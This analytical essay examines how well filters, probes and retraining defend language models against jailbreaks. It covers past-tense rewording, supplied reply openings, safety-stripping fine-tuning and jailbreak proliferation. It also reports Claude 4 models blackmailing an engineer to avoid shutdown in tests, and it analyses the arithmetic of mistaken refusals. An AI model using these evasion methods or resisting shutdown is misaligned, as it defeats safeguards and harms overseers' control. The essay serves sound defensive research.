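Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, with bounties of up to $35,000, and found no universal jailbreak. A jailbreak counted as universal only if it got the system to answer all eight target questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The one high-risk jailbreak they found, after 30 hours of work, got answers to six or seven of the questions.

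The bar reflects how Anthropic expects a non-expert to misuse a model. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic assumed that someone making a biological weapon would need help with dozens of queries over weeks or months. If so, a jailbreak that works only occasionally would be of limited use. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical attacker who has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a ten-step process. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers at every step is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

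With three independent attempts at each step, the chance of getting at least one detailed answer per step rises to 1 − 0.4³, or 93.6%, and the chance of getting all ten rises to about 52%. The attacker would still have to judge which answers to trust, and a non-expert often can't. This is a good reason to worry most about universal jailbreaks, but partial ones can still do harm, especially when the attacker has training.

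The absence of a universal jailbreak is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because a system no better than its predecessor could have passed by chance. In 695,000 queries against the separate filters, red-teamers found four attacks that got answers to all the questions. At that rate, 198,000 queries would produce about 1.1 such attacks on average, with roughly a one-in-three chance of finding none.

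Stronger attackers have broken related systems. Cunningham and colleagues note that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort. The UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (2026) describes the first fully automated attack known to have produced universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers. The attack took months of research to develop.

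### The arithmetic of rare misuse

A refusal rate of 0.05% is one request in 2,000, which most users would never notice, but it adds up to 500 refusals per million requests. The share of those refusals that are justified depends on how many of the million requests are harmful, which Anthropic doesn't publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It includes five case studies of biological research with possible weapons uses, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. These are selected examples, not a count, but they suggest that serious attempts are a tiny share of traffic.

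Suppose the filter catches 95% of harmful requests, about the rate the 2025 version achieved on held-out attacks, and refuses 500 of every million requests.

| Truly harmful requests per million (assumed) | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Share of refusals that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 1 | about 499 | 0.2% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 490.5 | 1.9% |
| 100 | 95 | 405 | 19% |

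When misuse is very rare, most of even an excellent filter's refusals are mistakes. With ten harmful requests in a million, about 98% of refusals hit harmless requests, even though the filter catches nearly all the misuse. The share of refusals that are justified equals the proportion of requests that are harmful, times the share of these that the filter catches, divided by the refusal rate.

The probe escalates about 55,000 requests in a million to the second stage of the cascade, where the combined check clears all but 500. If the probe refused requests by itself at the same threshold, it would refuse all 55,000, which is 110 times as many. At the prototype's rate, the system would refuse 440,000 in a million.

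Mistaken refusals are also unlikely to be spread evenly across users. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate filters did. If 10,000 of the million requests concern chemistry or biology, and nearly all the mistaken refusals are among these, about one in 20 of them is refused by mistake, and a chemistry teacher might be wrongly refused every day.

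In the middle row of the table, the filter refuses about 50 harmless requests for every harmful one it stops. That ratio is reasonable for preventing help with a nerve agent, but not for preventing rude language. It also makes a single refusal weak evidence against a user, so a company that banned everyone its filter flagged would mostly ban innocent people. Anthropic suggests investigating users who set off the filters repeatedly. Repeated refusals are stronger evidence, although a biologist doing legitimate work could also trigger them.

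### Filters in daily use

A filter protects only the traffic it checks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on its human-feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people generated around 133 million exchanges on these platforms, with no blocking filter to back up the model's own training. Inaccurate filters did not cause this gap, and red-teaming the systems where the filters ran would not have revealed it.

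Errors in the software around a filter can open smaller gaps. During the prototype's bounty programme, one report looked like a universal jailbreak until Sharma and colleagues traced it to a bug. The system had kept sending up to 128 more tokens after the output filter correctly flagged an answer.

Filters also need continuing repairs. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that it knew of no publicly available universal jailbreak since May 2025, when it launched upgraded filters and a bounty programme. Bounty hunters and outside testers had found jailbreaks privately. Anthropic had fixed all except the most recent, though more slowly than it had hoped. This is a good record if no attacker found the same weaknesses first, which Anthropic can't fully check.

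### Is a probe still part of the wrapper?

A probe leaves the model's weights unchanged, so by that test it belongs to the wrapper, but it is tied to the model more closely than a separate filter is. Sharma and colleagues built the later version of their filters from Claude 3.5 Haiku and used them to guard a different model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A probe, by contrast, works only on the activations of the model it was trained on. If a weight update changes what those activations represent, the developer may have to retrain the probe. A business that rents a closed model over the internet can't add a probe because it has no access to the activations.

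A probe also relies on what the model learned in training, because it can detect harm only if harmful and harmless exchanges produce different activations in the model. Anthropic argues that attackers find it much harder to manipulate these activations than the model's final answer. That is plausible, but the published red-teaming tested the probe together with a separate filter, so it doesn't show how well the probe alone would hold up against someone trying to fool it.

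The line between filtering and retraining could blur further. Cunningham and colleagues propose using signals from the filters as the model generates text, and training models to resist disguised requests. Only the training would change the model's weights, but using the signals would involve the filter in generating the answer as well as checking it.

### How retraining can damage a filter

A filter is a trained model, so further training can damage it. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three guard models, which are filters that other developers can download and adapt. The researchers fine-tuned IBM's Granite Guardian, Meta's LlamaGuard and the open-source WildGuard on 2,000 harmless examples from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers. On 20 harmful prompts, Granite Guardian's refusal rate fell from 85% to 0%, and WildGuard's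 fell from 35% to 5%. In a larger test on four collections of harmful requests, the success rate of attacks on WildGuard rose from 9.2% to 17.1% after fine-tuning.

The researchers explain this through the models' activations. In Granite Guardian, harmful and harmless prompts originally produced clearly different activations in the final layer, but after fine-tuning the measured difference was zero. They suggest that specialised guard models store the distinction in a few patterns of activation, so new training can easily overwrite it.

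These numbers are weaker evidence of a general collapse than they appear. LlamaGuard's refusal rate rose from 5% to 15%, and such a low starting rate on harmful prompts for a working filter is a sign that the test was a poor fit. The researchers searched the outputs for refusal phrases, but guard models normally answer with a label such as "unsafe". The training was also unusual for a filter, since Alpaca teaches a model to follow instructions rather than classify them. It would make more sense for a hospital adapting a filter to train it on labelled medical requests. Granite Guardian's outputs became incoherent, which a developer could discover by running a few known examples before release, but WildGuard's partial decline would be easier to miss.

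As a remedy, Hossain and colleagues penalised changes during fine-tuning to the activations that separate harmful from harmless prompts. Granite Guardian's refusal rate recovered to 75%, and the attack success rate on WildGuard fell to 3.6%, lower than before any fine-tuning. In one category of physical harm, however, attack success on WildGuard rose from 0% to 10%, probably a single prompt out of ten. The researchers attribute this to the examples they used for the penalty, which covered that category poorly.

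## Does retraining remove a failure or only cover it?

Unlike a filter, retraining changes the model itself, but most safety training teaches a model when to refuse. A model can be trained to refuse every question about nerve agents and still contain as much information about them as before.

What counts as removal depends on the failure. Retraining removes dangerous knowledge only if it leaves the model unable to provide that knowledge. It removes a bad tendency, such as flattery, only if the tendency also stops in situations that the training never covered.

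### What each method optimises

In refusal training, developers pair harmful requests with refusals and adjust the weights to minimise

loss = −log P(refusal | request).

The loss is small when the model is likely to give the refusal. Developers also include ordinary conversations, because a model trained only on refusals would soon refuse everything. A variant called direct preference optimisation trains on two answers to each request and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one.

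Refusal training covers only the kinds of wording in its data. Adversarial training adds to them by searching for attacks while the training runs. The developer looks for the version of each request that the current model handles worst, then adjusts the weights to minimise the average of

max over a of [−log P(refusal | a(request))],

where a stands for any attack that the search can produce. As the model improves, the search has to find harder attacks, which takes a lot of computation. The model may still fail on attacks outside the range of the search.

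Some researchers simulate the attack inside the model, so they don't have to write attack prompts. *ASGUARD* (Park, Park and Kang, 2025) describes one such method, developed by Yu and colleagues. It builds on the finding that many different jailbreaks suppress the same pattern of activations, which normally leads to a refusal. Yu and colleagues suppress this pattern during training, so the model has to learn to refuse without it.

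Circuit breakers, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, disrupt the activations behind harmful output. For harmful text, the developer compares the original model's activations, a, with those of the model in training, a′, and pushes their similarity towards zero:

similarity = (a · a′) / (|a| |a′|).

A similarity of 1 means that the two sets of activations point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are unrelated. When the retrained model begins a harmful answer, it should therefore fail to continue it and instead refuse or produce nonsense. On ordinary conversations, the training keeps the activations close to the original ones. Differently worded attacks should lead to similar activations once the model starts writing the harmful answer, so the developer doesn't need to anticipate the wording.

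### The first few words of a reply

In 2024, Qi and colleagues found that safety training mostly changed the first few words of a reply. Models had learned to begin with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry, but", and much of their safety depended on that opening. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria add in *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (2025) that such models don't learn why they should refuse.

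The loss helps to explain this. The probability of a whole refusal is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the loss is a sum:

loss = −log p₁ − log p₂ − … − log p_T,

where p₁ is the probability of the first token and each later p is the probability of a token given those before it. Suppose, with invented figures, that an untrained model has a 1% chance of opening with the first token of a refusal, but then continues the refusal with a probability of 95% for each of 20 further tokens. The first token contributes about 4.6 to the loss and the other 20 together contribute about 1.0. More than 80% of the loss comes from one token, and the model can reduce most of it by learning a new opening.

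An attacker who can supply the start of the reply can skip the opening refusal. Yeo and colleagues tested this on two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Both refused all 100 harmful requests when asked plainly. When the researchers supplied the first words of a compliant reply, the attack worked on 41% of the requests with Llama and 56% with Qwen. OpenAI doesn't let users supply these words to GPT-4.1 mini, so a restriction in the wrapper can block this attack when a company runs the model on its own servers.

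Fine-tuning that undoes safety can be just as shallow. Yeo and colleagues trained the models to comply with harmful requests and found that their predictions changed most in the first tokens of a harmful answer. After this training, Llama could still recognise a request as harmful but answered it anyway.

### Training a model to state the user's intent

One response to shallow safety training is to make the model state what the user seems to want before it decides whether to refuse. Yeo and colleagues trained models to begin each reply this way, using 100 disguised harmful requests and 500 harmless ones (1,000 for GPT-4.1 mini). For each harmful request, another AI model wrote out the hidden purpose followed by a refusal. The statements didn't label requests as safe or harmful, because a wrong label could have caused a needless refusal.

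They tested the models on the same 100 harmful requests under several attacks. In one, an AI model rewrote each request in up to three rounds of 15 parallel attempts, using the replies to improve the next round. In another, an automated search changed the end of a prompt up to 1,000 times. An attack counted as successful if an AI judge gave the answer the highest score for harmfulness.

| Model and attack | No added defence | Extra refusal training | Intent training |
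|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, automated rewriting | 88% | 98% | 19% |
| Llama, automated search | 90% | 92% | 7% |
| Llama, supplied opening | 41% | 23% | 3% |
| Qwen, automated rewriting | 99% | 100% | 22% |
| Qwen, automated search | 99% | 94% | 49% |
| Qwen, supplied opening | 56% | 61% | 3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, automated rewriting | 98% | 96% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, automated search | 63% | 48% | 0% |

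Extra refusal training barely reduced the success rate of the automated attacks, and sometimes increased it. Intent training helped in every row of the table, but an attacker could still get GPT-4.1 mini to answer 40 of the 100 requests.

Part of the difference may come from the training examples. The refusal training used plainly harmful requests, while the intent training used disguised ones, which look more like the attacks in the test. A separate experiment gives some evidence that stating the intent also matters. It started from a version of Llama that had no training as an assistant, and compared training with and without statements of intent. The model trained with these statements was much safer and refused fewer harmless requests.

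Stating a request's intent does not protect a model by itself. When the researchers left out the disguised harmful requests and trained Llama only on harmless ones paired with their intentions, Llama remained easy to attack. About 60 harmful examples were enough for a robust defence.

The side effects were modest. Llama's accuracy fell by 4.8 percentage points on a set of science questions and by 2.2 points on school mathematics, while Qwen's did not fall on either. Intent training reduced Llama's and GPT-4.1 mini's refusals on 250 harmless requests with alarming words, such as a question about how to "smash" an exam, whereas extra refusal training increased refusals substantially.

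Yeo and colleagues also compared intent training with filters. To test the filters, they left Llama's weights unchanged and added either OpenAI's commercial moderation service or the open filter Llama Guard 3. Automated rewriting still succeeded on more than half the requests, compared with 19% for the intent-trained model with no filter. OpenAI's filter also made the system refuse many more harmless requests.

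This comparison favours retraining over two ready-made filters, but it doesn't cover more specialised filters such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. Yeo and colleagues suggest combining the approaches by using a filter to decide when the model should analyse the user's intent. That would save computation, because an intent-trained model otherwise writes out this analysis for every harmless question.

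Intent training already depends partly on the wrapper, because the researchers gave the trained models a special system prompt and added a marker after every request to make the model begin its reply with the intent. They found the marker especially useful against attackers who supply the start of the reply. The written intentions can also help a model that never had the training. When the researchers added them to attacks that had succeeded on the original models and ran those attacks again, the attacks almost always failed on GPT-4.1 mini and failed much more often on Llama, but the intentions helped Qwen less.

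### The cost of repairing one known weakness

Some models refuse a harmful request in the present tense but answer it in the past tense. Park and colleagues compared several repairs for this weakness and proposed their own, ASGuard. They first looked for attention heads, components that carry information from one part of a text to another, that were active only when the past-tense attack worked, and found 11 in Llama 3.1 8B. They then learned how much to strengthen or weaken each part of these heads' output, trained the model to refuse with that adjustment in place, and then removed it. By then, the model should have learned to refuse in another way.

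Each repair had to reduce the attack's success without making the model refuse too much or forget what it knew. The researchers summarised the side effects in a robustness score:

R = ⅓ × [(T − T₀)/(100 − T₀) + 1 − (H − H₀)/(100 − H₀) + 1 − |M − M₀|/M₀].

T is the percentage of toxic requests the model refuses, H is the percentage of harmless but suspicious-looking requests it refuses, and M is its score on a general knowledge test. The subscript 0 marks values before the repair. The researchers multiply R by 100.

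| Repair on Llama 3.1 8B | Attack success | Toxic requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 88.5% | 28.9% | – |
| Refusal training, 5% refusals in the data | 21% | 94.1% | 50.8% | 72.4 |
| Refusal training, 30% refusals in the data | 3% | 91.9% | 80.3% | 52.2 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 38% | 90.2% | 33.2% | 69.5 |
| Steering activations towards refusal, no retraining | 41% | 87.9% | 29.7% | 64.5 |
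| Circuit breakers | 0% | 85.1% | 84.8% | 30.6 |
| Representation bending | 11% | 96.1% | 77.9% | 65.7 |
| ASGuard | 8% | 96.4% | 66.8% | 71.8 |

Representation bending trains the model to move its activations away from unsafe states and towards safe ones.

Circuit breakers stopped the attack completely, but the repaired model refused harmless requests almost as often as toxic ones. The first term of the score is (85.1 − 88.5)/(100 − 88.5), or about −0.30, because the model refused slightly fewer toxic requests than before. The second is 1 − (84.8 − 28.9)/(100 − 28.9), or about 0.21. The third is 1 because general knowledge did not change. The three terms average 0.306, for a score of 30.6.

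The score is lenient, though. An unchanged model would score 66.7, since it gains nothing on toxic requests and loses nothing elsewhere. A model that refused every request, toxic or harmless, but kept its general knowledge would also score 66.7. Qwen came close to this after refusal training with 30% refusals in the data. It refused 98.5% of the harmless requests and still scored 66.4.

The table's separate columns show that every retraining method raised refusals of harmless requests by about 1.0 to 1.6 percentage points for each point by which it reduced attack success. On Llama, the increase was about 1.1 points for ASGuard and 1.3 for circuit breakers, so ASGuard did less damage, but its effect was hardly limited to attacks. On Qwen, ASGuard cut attack success from 51% to 8% and raised refusals of harmless requests from 12.9% to 70.5%. These requests are deliberately difficult, so the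 model would refuse a much smaller share of ordinary traffic.

The circuit-breaker result also depends on the model. Attack success fell only from 51% to 47% on Qwen, from 38% to 36% on Google's Gemma 2 9B and from 28% to 20% on the open model OLMo 2 7B. Refusals of harmless requests changed by no more than one percentage point on all three. Park and colleagues chose the training settings for each model, and the settings for Llama seem to have been much more forceful in practice. The 0% and 84.8% figures therefore come from one setup, run by the developers of a competing method.

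Park and colleagues also took their training and test prompts from the same collection of 100 harmful requests, so the attack figures are little evidence of how the model handles requests it wasn't trained on. They tested separately whether the defense transferred to two unrelated kinds of jailbreak on Llama. After ASGuard, the success rate of one fell from 15% to 1%, and the other's fell from 30% to 15%. Some of this improvement could come from the model refusing anything suspicious more readily.

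A control experiment supports the same conclusion. The researchers applied the full procedure to ten randomly chosen heads unrelated to the attack. Attack success fell to 5%, lower than with the right heads, but refusals of harmless requests rose to 89%. The refusal training could evidently suppress the attack wherever the researchers intervened, and choosing the right heads meant the model refused fewer harmless requests.

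Park and colleagues then examined whether ASGuard had removed the mechanism. When they repeated the search for responsible heads, ten of the original 11 no longer appeared. Yet several of these heads still distinguished past from present tense, and one did so with 73.4% accuracy, up from 71.9%. The researchers suggest that the training sharpened the distinction, but the increase is weak evidence for this because it could be a single extra correct answer in 64. The results do suggest that the model still notices tense but no longer treats it as a reason to comply. Developers should want this outcome for a weakness like this one, because a model needs to understand tense.

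### When a better test score does not carry over

An unwanted tendency can appear in situations that have little in common, which makes it harder to tell whether retraining has removed it. Anthropic met this problem with its Claude 4 models. In fictional tests where the models could pursue a goal by unethical means, some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this mainly to a gap in the safety training in *Teaching Claude Why*. Nearly all of that training consisted of chats, while the tests had the models act on their own with software tools.

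The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 cases similar to the tests, in which the assistant always behaved well. Its average rate of misbehaviour across three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant's answers in the training data also explained the ethical reasons for its choice, the rate fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much of this data, it fell to about 1%.

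Separate automated audits did not show a matching improvement. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it removes a useful warning sign without making the model much safer in general. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on this kind of data, and the model almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations very different from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on the data. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments on Sonnet 4.

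Training on ethical advice worked better. In these examples, the assistant gave careful advice to a user facing a dilemma and never had to resist temptation itself. About 3 million tokens of advice reduced misbehaviour as much as 85 million tokens of test-like cases, and the resulting model had the best overall score on the audits. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should think and act. Without this rewriting, training on advice only reduced the misbehaviour rate from 22% to 19%.

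Training on documents about the constitution combined with stories about AI systems that behave well had a similar effect. In one experiment, it cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through later training, which matters because developers rarely stop after one update.

Kutasov and colleagues still consider training on the known failure sensible for a narrow problem, such as susceptibility to one specific jailbreak. They object to it when the failed test is a symptom of something broader.

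Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside the company's models, was still pessimistic about such training months after the successes with ethical advice. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Retraining on the same examples can teach different models different lessons. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models first on documents about the values they were supposed to have, then on examples of good behaviour. Models given identical examples could adopt different values, depending on the earlier documents. A developer therefore can't judge a weight update from its training data alone.

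The best evidence against the view that retraining only covers a failure comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents, built with Claude Opus 4.8, look for ways to retrain models against ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. The agents worked on one failure at a time and tried to improve the models' scores on several public tests of it at once. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) gives the example of privacy violations, which have three such tests.

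The best methods also reduced the failures on a test the agents had not used, in audits over several turns of conversation, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They largely preserved general ability, and they outperformed the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. A training run took about 30 minutes on a single processor, far less than retraining a commercial model.

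These results are compatible with those of Kutasov and colleagues, who trained on one type of scenario and checked for misbehaviour in general. Chen and colleagues started with failures that researchers could already measure in several ways, then checked for the same failures elsewhere. Weight updates seem to carry over best when the developer has defined the failure well and can test it in more than one way. Chen and colleagues' success on ten separate failures doesn't guarantee that a developer could fix all ten in one model without side effects.

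### When the weights leave the developer's servers

Retraining changes the model's weights, so its effects stay with any copy of them. If a company publishes the weights or a thief copies them, whoever runs the model can leave out the system prompt and filters, but the model's learned refusals remain at first. Those refusals also work inside a company when the filters are off, as they were on Anthropic's contractor platforms.

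But anyone who has the weights can train the model again. Yeo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama and Qwen on 100 harmful requests with compliant answers. The models had refused every plainly harmful request in the test before this fine-tuning, but afterwards Llama answered 71% of them and Qwen 70%. A hundred examples are too few to teach a model the content of so many harmful answers, so the models must have already contained most of that knowledge.

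Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety by accident. A business that adapts an open model for customer service may therefore lose some of the model's safeguards without noticing. Hossain and colleagues found that harmless training caused similar damage to the open filters they tested.

Intent-trained models did much better, with an attack success rate of 0% after harmful fine-tuning. But the researchers had mixed ten safety examples, including statements of intent, into the harmful training data. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service could do this with its customers' data, but someone who stole the model would have no reason to. They could also leave out the marker that makes the model state the user's intent. The 0% therefore applies to fine-tuning that the developer controls.

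A person with the weights can also suppress the signal in the model's activations that leads to a refusal. Intent training made a mild form of this attack less effective, but a stronger form still worked on a significant proportion of requests. The stronger form also made the model less competent. On a test of knowledge that could help with biological weapons, it lowered the intent-trained Llama's accuracy from 70.3% to 60.7%. The mild form was enough against the original Llama, whose accuracy rose from 70.7% to 74.3%.

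Without any attack, Llama's accuracy on the biology questions was almost the same before intent training (70.7%) and after it (70.3%). The training changed which requests the model would fulfill but left its knowledge of biology nearly intact. Its accuracy in chemistry fell from 56.7% to 47.0%, so some knowledge may have become harder to reach, although the researchers were not trying to remove any.

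To remove a dangerous ability, a developer has to work on the model's knowledge as well as its refusals. Anthropic has studied a method that starts when the model first learns from text. It confines knowledge with both harmless and dangerous uses to separate modules, which the developer can switch on or off. In principle, a company could give vetted biologists the full model and publish a version without the biology module. Fine-tuning on 100 examples should not restore knowledge missing from the published weights, though an attacker with enough data could still teach the model that knowledge again.

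## Does a patch for a known failure also stop reworded versions?

Whether a patch stops prompts that its developer never saw depends largely on how they differ from the examples used to make it.

### Three levels of rewording

Suppose a model refuses to explain a crime when a user asks in the present tense but explains it when the user asks in the past tense. The developer finds one such prompt and patches the weakness. Later prompts can differ from it at three levels:

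- the same request in other words, such as a paraphrase that stays in the past tense;
- the same technique with a different request, such as a past-tense question about another crime;
- a new technique, such as stating the request in mathematical symbols.

A patch can work at the first level and fail at the third because training picks up whatever separates the bad examples from ordinary prompts. If every bad example names the same poison, a filter can learn to look for that name and will catch any paraphrase that keeps it. If the examples cover many crimes but all use the past tense, the filter can learn to flag past-tense questions about crime, including crimes that were not in its training data. Neither rule catches a request written in mathematical symbols. To catch one, the filter would have to detect the harmful purpose in any form, and it can score perfectly on a few examples of one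 technique without learning to do this. A provider can therefore block a widely shared jailbreak prompt while its technique still works in other prompts.

### Capital letters

Some filters fail even at the first level. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, trained several small filters, each with about 400 million weights, on the same 29,095 prompts. When they put the test prompts in capitals, which changes the tokens a filter receives but not what the prompt asks for, every filter's accuracy fell, by 8 to 23 percentage points.

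Accuracy here is the average of the share of unsafe prompts that the filter flags and the share of safe prompts that it lets through, so guessing scores 50%. The table shows four of the filters. A decoder processes a prompt from left to right, and an encoder processes it in both directions. The last column gives results on a separate collection that mixes plain prompts with jailbreaks.

| Filter | Normal text | Capitals | Collection with jailbreaks |
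|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder, score only | 80.8% | 57.6% | 56.5% |
| Decoder, verdict in words | 81.3% | 62.2% | 57.7% |
| Decoder, verdict and reason | 82.6% | 74.1% | 68.7% |
| Encoder, score only | 84.6% | 75.3% | 69.6% |

The first decoder did little better than guessing on text in capitals. The decoder trained to add a one-sentence reason lost less than half as much accuracy as the one that wrote only a verdict. Because it writes the reason after the verdict, the reason can't influence the verdict, so the benefit must come from training. Kutasov and colleagues saw a similar benefit when they added reasons to Claude's training answers.

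These are research models. A developer could fix the problem with capitals by converting every prompt to lower case before the filter checks it, but that would be another narrow patch and wouldn't help with misspellings or paraphrases. The accuracy figures also combine two kinds of error, so they don't show whether capitals made the filters miss harmful prompts or flag harmless ones.

### Patching a filter from one example

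In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct experiment on the second level. They measured how well a developer could block a jailbreak technique after seeing only a few successful attacks, in some tests just one.

The researchers began with six known jailbreak techniques. They gave an observed attack to a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, which summarised the strategy and applied it to a different harmful request. They repeated this 1,000 times for each technique and called the process jailbreak proliferation. Many of the generated attacks were faulty, but they still gave the defences far more examples than the developer had observed.

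Peng and colleagues used the generated attacks, together with harmless prompts, to update five defences:

- They fine-tuned an existing input filter, Llama Guard 2.
- They had a language model write text patterns that match the attacks.
- They trained a simple classifier on numerical summaries of the prompts.
- They left the filter's weights alone and showed it the five most similar known attacks before each decision.
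- They added a reminder about safety to the user's prompt, which a language model had written and revised until it worked.

All five are patches to the wrapper. The weights of the guarded models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, stayed the same throughout.

The researchers then tested the defences on harmful requests that had not appeared in the observed attacks. In the familiar test, attackers used the same version of each technique as before. In the unfamiliar test, they used a variant that the defences had not been trained on, such as hiding requests in a different cipher.

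The fine-tuned filter did best. Given one example of each technique, it cut the attack success rate by a factor of more than 240 in the familiar test and more than 15 in the unfamiliar one. Most of this improvement depended on the generated attacks. Across both tests, the success rate was about 12% when the researchers trained the filter on the observed attacks alone and about 1.3% when they added all the generated ones.

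With one example per technique, the text patterns also cut the success of familiar attacks more than 15-fold. They did much worse on the variants, as expected, because they match literal strings. The added reminder sometimes worked better on the variants than on the familiar attacks, perhaps because it leaves the decision to the guarded model and depends less on the form of the attack.

The unfamiliar test falls between the second and third levels. Each variant belonged to a technique the developer had already observed, so the results don't show whether patches for five techniques would help against a sixth. The researchers could have tested this with the same data by leaving out one technique at a time.

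The fine-tuned filter raised refusals of harmless prompts only slightly, but those prompts came from ordinary conversations with ChatGPT, few of which would have included coded messages or the elaborate set-up of a jailbreak. A filter could therefore do well by treating every coded message as an attack, whatever its content. That might be acceptable for a chatbot that rarely gets coded messages, but it would block people who had a good reason to send them.

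### A change of tense

The past-tense example comes from Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo rephrase each of 100 harmful requests as a question about the past, up to 20 times. They counted the attack on a request as successful if at least one version got a harmful answer. Two other language models judged the answers.

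| Model | Direct request (GPT-4 as judge) | Past tense (GPT-4 as judge) | Past tense (Llama 3 70B as judge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 27% | 9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 25% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 47% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 74% | 51% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 6% | 82% | 41% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1% | 83% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 65% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 56% |
| o1-mini | 3% | 84% | 50% |
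| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 50% |

These scores are for models from 2024. Part of the increase comes from repeated attempts, but a single past-tense question still worked on GPT-4o 57% of the time, up from 1%. The researchers used no special technique beyond changing the tense.

The study also shows that a developer can block an old attack and remain exposed to a new one. With Llama 3 as the judge, attack strings that an automated search had produced for another model worked on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% of requests to the newer GPT-4o. With the same judge, rewording the requests in the past tense worked on 47% of them for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 65% for GPT-4o. The model R2D2 was adversarially trained against this kind of automated search, but the past tense still worked on 98 of the 100 requests, with GPT-4 as the judge.

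Refusal training in English carries over fairly well to other languages, so it is unclear why tense matters so much. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that a model's activations are similar for the same request in two languages but different for the past and present tenses, though they didn't test this. Requests reworded in the future tense also got past refusals, but less often than those in the past tense, with success rates of 61% on GPT-4o and 5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

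The researchers tested whether retraining could teach a model to refuse harmful requests reworded in the past tense. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, and tested it on the other 50. They also varied how many ordinary conversations they included in the training data.

| Share of refusals in the training data | Past-tense attack success | Harmless requests refused |
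|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

So the patch worked at the second level, because the model learned to refuse past-tense requests it had not been trained on. But the mixtures that nearly eliminated the attack also made the model refuse at least 22% of the harmless requests. Those requests were borderline and on the same topics as the harmful ones, so the rate in ordinary use would be lower. The 2% mixture may be the better choice for many products, because it stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that had succeeded and raised needless refusals by only three percentage points.

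The side effect was worse in the four open models that Park and colleagues tested. Training on data that was 30% refusals cut the attack's success rate to 8% or less on every model, but each one then refused at least 80% of harmless requests that looked suspicious.

Changing the tense also got requests past filters. The input filters on OpenAI's o1 models blocked 78% of the direct requests on average, but only 27% of the past-tense ones. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had no access to the filters and had not tried to evade them. Evidently the filters, like the models' own refusals, depended partly on how a request was worded.

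Later models have done better, though unevenly. In August 2025, *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise* (OpenAI, 2025) reported OpenAI's tests of both companies' models on 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 variations. The companies had relaxed some safeguards outside the models, so the results mostly reflect the models themselves. Older styles of jailbreak had largely stopped working on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which were most vulnerable to the past tense. OpenAI's o3 resisted it better, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 still failed much more often, over a year after the weakness became public.

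Mukhopadhyay (2026) reports in *PAST2HARM* that past-tense rewording also works on image generators. These retests don't cover the leading language models of late 2026, so the old success rates are weak evidence of how often the rewording would work on them.

Some of the recorded successes may not have been very harmful. In one of OpenAI's examples, Claude answered a question about how people had promoted racism in the past by listing discriminatory laws, segregated schools and other things a history textbook would include. Andriushchenko and Flammarion likewise found that o1's answers were often too general to help an attacker much. A past-tense question is a slightly different request, and sometimes a model should answer it, so a developer can't simply train the model to refuse every question about past crimes.

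### New techniques

At the third level, filters can miss most unsafe prompts. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports that LlamaGuard-8B, an open filter, caught 72% of plainly worded unsafe prompts. Against three jailbreak techniques that were not in its training data, it caught 50%, 20% and 12%.

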